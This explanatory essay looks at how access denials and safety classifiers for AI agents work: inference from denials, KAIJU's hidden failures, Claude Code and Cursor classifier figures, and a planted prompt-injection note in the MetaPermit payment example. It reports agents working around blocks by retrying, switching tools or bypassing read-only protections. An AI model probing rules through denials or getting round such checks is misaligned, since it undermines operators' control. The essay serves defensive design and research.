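An agent that remembers plain denials can eventually learn as much as an explanation would have told it. The denial of 3 March left two possible access levels, "none" and "read". The successful lookup a week later ruled out "none", so the agent learned 2 bits from the two results together. It would also have learned 2 bits if the database had denied the lookup, because only "none" would have remained. Leaving out the explanation kept the rule from the agent for one week. Without a record of the first result, the agent would have learned only about 0.4 bits from the successful lookup, which would have ruled out one of four levels.

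Rules that contain numbers usually take longer to infer. Suppose a shop's agent may issue refunds up to a limit, which is equally likely to be any multiple of €50 from €50 to €800. A message that states the limit conveys 4 bits. Now suppose the agent handles four ordinary tickets, and the system denies a refund of €450, allows one of €250, denies one of €350 and allows one of €300. Each result halves the list of possible limits, and after the fourth the agent knows that the limit is €300. Real tickets would rarely halve the list every time, and a second denial of €450 would add no information.

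Even generic failures add up. Two independent ones on different days convey about 0.97 bits about production, almost as much as one plain denial.

In principle, a system could keep a record of what it has disclosed. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* explores this idea for queries over secret data. The system models what the person asking already knows, estimates what they would know after the answer, and uses that estimate to decide whether to answer. As with Brewer and Nash's rule, the record would have to cover the agent's memory. A system also can't withhold the result of a write request the way it can refuse to answer a question, because the agent can usually tell whether the write went through.

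### Research on feedback since 2004

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) describes the same trade-off for human users. Good feedback is especially useful when permissions depend on conditions that change unpredictably, such as the time of day or room temperature, but too much detail may reveal a confidential policy.

The Know system uses ordered binary decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart that tests yes-or-no conditions in a fixed order until it reaches a decision. It also uses cost functions, presumably to suggest easy remedies, such as trying again in an hour, before difficult ones, such as changing jobs. A meta-policy determines what the feedback may disclose about the access policy. Operators can therefore decide separately whether a rule blocks an action and whether the person it blocks may know about the rule.

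*Interactive Access Control for Autonomic Systems* (2008) extends the problem to software clients, whose position is much like an agent's. A client may have all the credentials it needs for a service without knowing it, but it is unrealistic to expect servers to publish their security policies.

Poor feedback also affects the people who have to fix a denial. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators resolve access denials and found that many security misconfigurations resulted from trial and error. They argue that one fundamental reason is inadequate feedback. At the invented company, an administrator who saw only "request failed" might give token A full access to production just to close the ticket. The agent could then end up with far more access than if the denial had explained the rule.

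*EXTree* (2026) lists "what constitutes actionable feedback" after a denial as an open question for systems whose access rules depend on attributes of the user, the resource and the circumstances. It organises a policy by how hard each attribute is to change, so that the system can find an easy route from a denial to an approval. For example, an agent can wait until office hours, but it can't change which department owns a table.

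An explanation of a denial can be true and still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests for this by checking whether the system would allow the request if the person changed the facts the explanation names and nothing else. Suppose one rule blocks the address correction because token A lacks write access, and another blocks it because the database accepts changes only at night. A message that mentions only the first rule is correct, but an agent that gets write access and tries again at noon will still fail.

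### KAIJU's generic failure

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes an agent system that hides the reason for a denial from the model. The model drafts a plan of tool calls, and ordinary software runs it. Before each call, a gate checks that the tool is on an approved list, that the call's impact is within the task's limit, and that an outside service allows access to the resource.

When KAIJU's gate blocks a call, the model that reviews progress is told only that a step failed, though the gate may have much more information. In one example, an outside service refuses a request to navigate to a zone and returns the reason, which is that the zone is outside authorized airspace, but the gate doesn't pass this on to the model. The effect is similar to a web server returning a 404 to hide a forbidden page, except that KAIJU hides the restriction instead of the resource.

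Guerin and Guerin argue that a model that is told why a call failed can adapt to the rule and test its limits. They cite research in which adaptive attackers defeated all 12 defences tested.

The drawback is that the model can't distinguish a denial from a fault, so it responds to both in the same way. After a failure, a planning model may retry with different parameters, substitute another tool or skip the step. The gate checks the replacement calls too, so the agent still can't break the gate's rules. But those rules may allow more than anyone has authorized, and within them the agent will keep trying other ways to do something its operators meant to stop. SafeCoEvo's instruction not to work around a safety block would not help here, because the model receives no indication that it was blocked.

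KAIJU also can't stop to ask the user. In one test, a conventional agent found that some software was missing and asked for permission to install it, while KAIJU found another method and finished in 31.7 seconds. Trying other methods is much less useful when someone needs to grant a permission. For the address correction, KAIJU could at best report that it couldn't make the change, and someone would still have to find out why. The paper's experiments compare speed and completion rates, so they don't show whether hiding the reason for a denial makes the system safer.

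### Explained denials in Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, gives the agent a reason when its classifier (the model that approves or blocks actions) blocks a call. It also instructs the agent to treat the boundary in good faith by finding a safer path and not trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic, the program stops the agent and turns to the user after three consecutive denials or 20 in one session. If there is no user interface, it ends the process.

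These limits should rarely stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls, on average, before reaching 20 wrongful denials. Three in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an agent that retries a harmless action in a slightly different form may be wrongly blocked again for the same reason.

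Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe its classifier as a small model that can open files before deciding whether to allow an action, because the safety of a command such as `python script.py` depends on what the script does. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and the agent can often narrow the action or choose a different tool without interrupting the user.

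A denial from one of these classifiers can depend on what the user has asked for, whereas the production database refuses token A's update regardless of the ticket. Auto mode's classifier may block a command because the user hasn't clearly asked for it, then allow the same command after the user's next message. An agent that notes "I can't delete branches" after such a block has recorded a judgment about one request as a permanent limit. This mistake is less likely if the denial message includes the reason and the agent stores it.

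Classifiers can also be inconsistent. Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly and found that when the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or prompt was usually too vague. An agent that remembered one of those blocks would have wrongly concluded that a rule prohibited the action.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic published its first figures before auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and several more in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Gomes and McPeak's figures are undated.

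| What the company measured | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions that auto mode blocked | Before August 2026 | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions that auto mode missed | Before August 2026 | 52 actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data that auto mode missed | Before August 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands caught | August 2026 | 1,053 commands, one shown to each paid tester | Auto mode 89%, testers 13.6% |
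| Synthetic attacks that auto mode missed | August 2026 | Not stated | 12% before improvements, 7% after |
| Prompt injections that succeeded in auto mode | August 2026 | 720 attempts | None |
| Reviewed actions that Cursor's classifier blocked | Undated | Not stated | About 4% |
| Cursor chats with at least one interruption | Undated | Not stated | About 7% |

With a sample of only 52, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as having the user's consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

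The human testers in the comparison were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be at work. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The injection result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without it.

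Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, but the published measurements cover only Claude Code.

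Cursor's team built its tests from 6,122 labelled examples of real agent actions and a set of synthetic dangerous ones. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions the system failed to block, so its low blocking rate could mean that it classifies actions accurately or that it allows too many.

All the figures in the table come from the companies, although outside firms ran some of Anthropic's tests. The figures measure blocking, so they don't show whether an agent behaves better after an explanation than after a plain refusal, or whether the appeal to good faith makes any difference.

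### Tests of the wording

Sankar and colleagues compared plain denials with explained ones. With explanations, agents repeated fewer blocked calls and recovered from 48 blocked actions, up from 34 with plain denials. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%. Four of the five models improved, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once per condition, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. A language model that judged the runs found policy violations in 6.5% of those with explanations and 5.6% of those with plain denials. The explanations helped agents correct particular calls, but there is no sign that they made agents more compliant in general.

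*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a different type of refusal, in which a search tool refused to return results. It measured how often agents then declined to answer questions that had no supporting passage. The figures are averages for two models, Haiku and Qwen3-8B.

| Tool's response | Agents declined to answer |
|---|---|
| A direct instruction | 92.5% |
| An explanation | 83.7% |
| A bare refusal | 79.5% |
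| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A mild warning | 29.2% |

A direct instruction worked better than an explanation, which is mildly encouraging for auto mode's good-faith message. But the stronger models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, complied less. On one set of questions, Sonnet 5.5 responded to refusals by rephrasing its searches, and its average call count rose from 2.2 to 4.3. These models could often answer correctly from their own knowledge, which breaks no access rule, so the result may not carry over to access denials.

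Lim and Neo's read-only file is closer to an access denial, and agents bypassed its protection far less often once a project rule forbade doing so. The rule was in the project's instructions, not in the denial, but the result suggests that the most useful thing a denial can tell an agent is that the restriction is intentional, which KAIJU's generic failure leaves out.

### A next step for the agent and the full reason for the operator

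A denial can give the agent and the operator different information. For the address correction, the agent could receive an approved next step: "This restriction is deliberate. Save a script in `data-fixes` for review. Reference 4127." The operator could use the same reference to look up the ticket, the command, the credential, the missing permission and the rule that caused the denial. The agent's message conveys the same 1 bit about production as a plain denial, because it doesn't reveal whether token A can read the table. If no procedure exists, the agent can pass the reference to an administrator, who can grant the right permission without trial and error.

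In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), each rule comes with a message that gives the agent the reason for a denial or the action it should take next. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but the agent reads a planted note with instructions to pay Eve instead. The system blocks the transfer to Eve and warns the agent that the user didn't specify this recipient. The agent then pays Bob. The warning reveals only that a payment has to match the user's request, which doesn't need to be secret.

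*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) also supports this idea. Enforcement alone eliminated the security failures in its tests but could leave legitimate tasks unfinished. When the agents also received trusted guidance on how to recover, some models completed substantially more tasks safely.

Somebody has to write the next steps, though software could supply a few. Sankar and colleagues built a search for a call similar to the denied one that the policy permits and that preserves the user's intent. It found one for 88 of 252 denials caused by the values in a call, typically in two milliseconds. They ran the search only on recorded denials, so no agent has yet received its suggestions during a task.

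A suggested next step can also disclose a rule. In one of their examples, an account has spent 60 units of its 100-unit budget, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. If the system suggests 40 instead, the agent can infer how much is left. Suggesting that the agent ask a supervisor about amounts this large would reveal less but take up the supervisor's time.

Both the operator's half of the arrangement and AC4A's Ask mode work only if people read what they are shown. Anthropic now reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users may therefore scrutinize a request that explains what the agent wants to do and why more closely than a routine permission prompt, although they may also reject more plans because plans contain more to disagree with.

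Most of the invented company's rules don't need this treatment. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include open design, which holds that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. If the operators would be willing to state openly that production is read-only, they may as well say so in the denial. Withholding the reason makes more sense when it involves confidential facts about other people or an investigation in progress. In those cases, the operators also have to store the reason in a log that the agent can't read.

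An approved next step should expire when the circumstances change. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, raising a payment's fee from 20 to 21 invalidates the earlier approval, even though the new fee is within the permitted limit. An agent that saves "use `data-fixes`" in its notes should also save the date and the ticket.

The agent also needs to know who wrote the next step. Anyone who can put text in a tool result could label their own instruction "approved next step", so the program around the model should deliver real approved steps separately from the tool's output. The agent's notes should record whether each step came from that program or from the tool's output.
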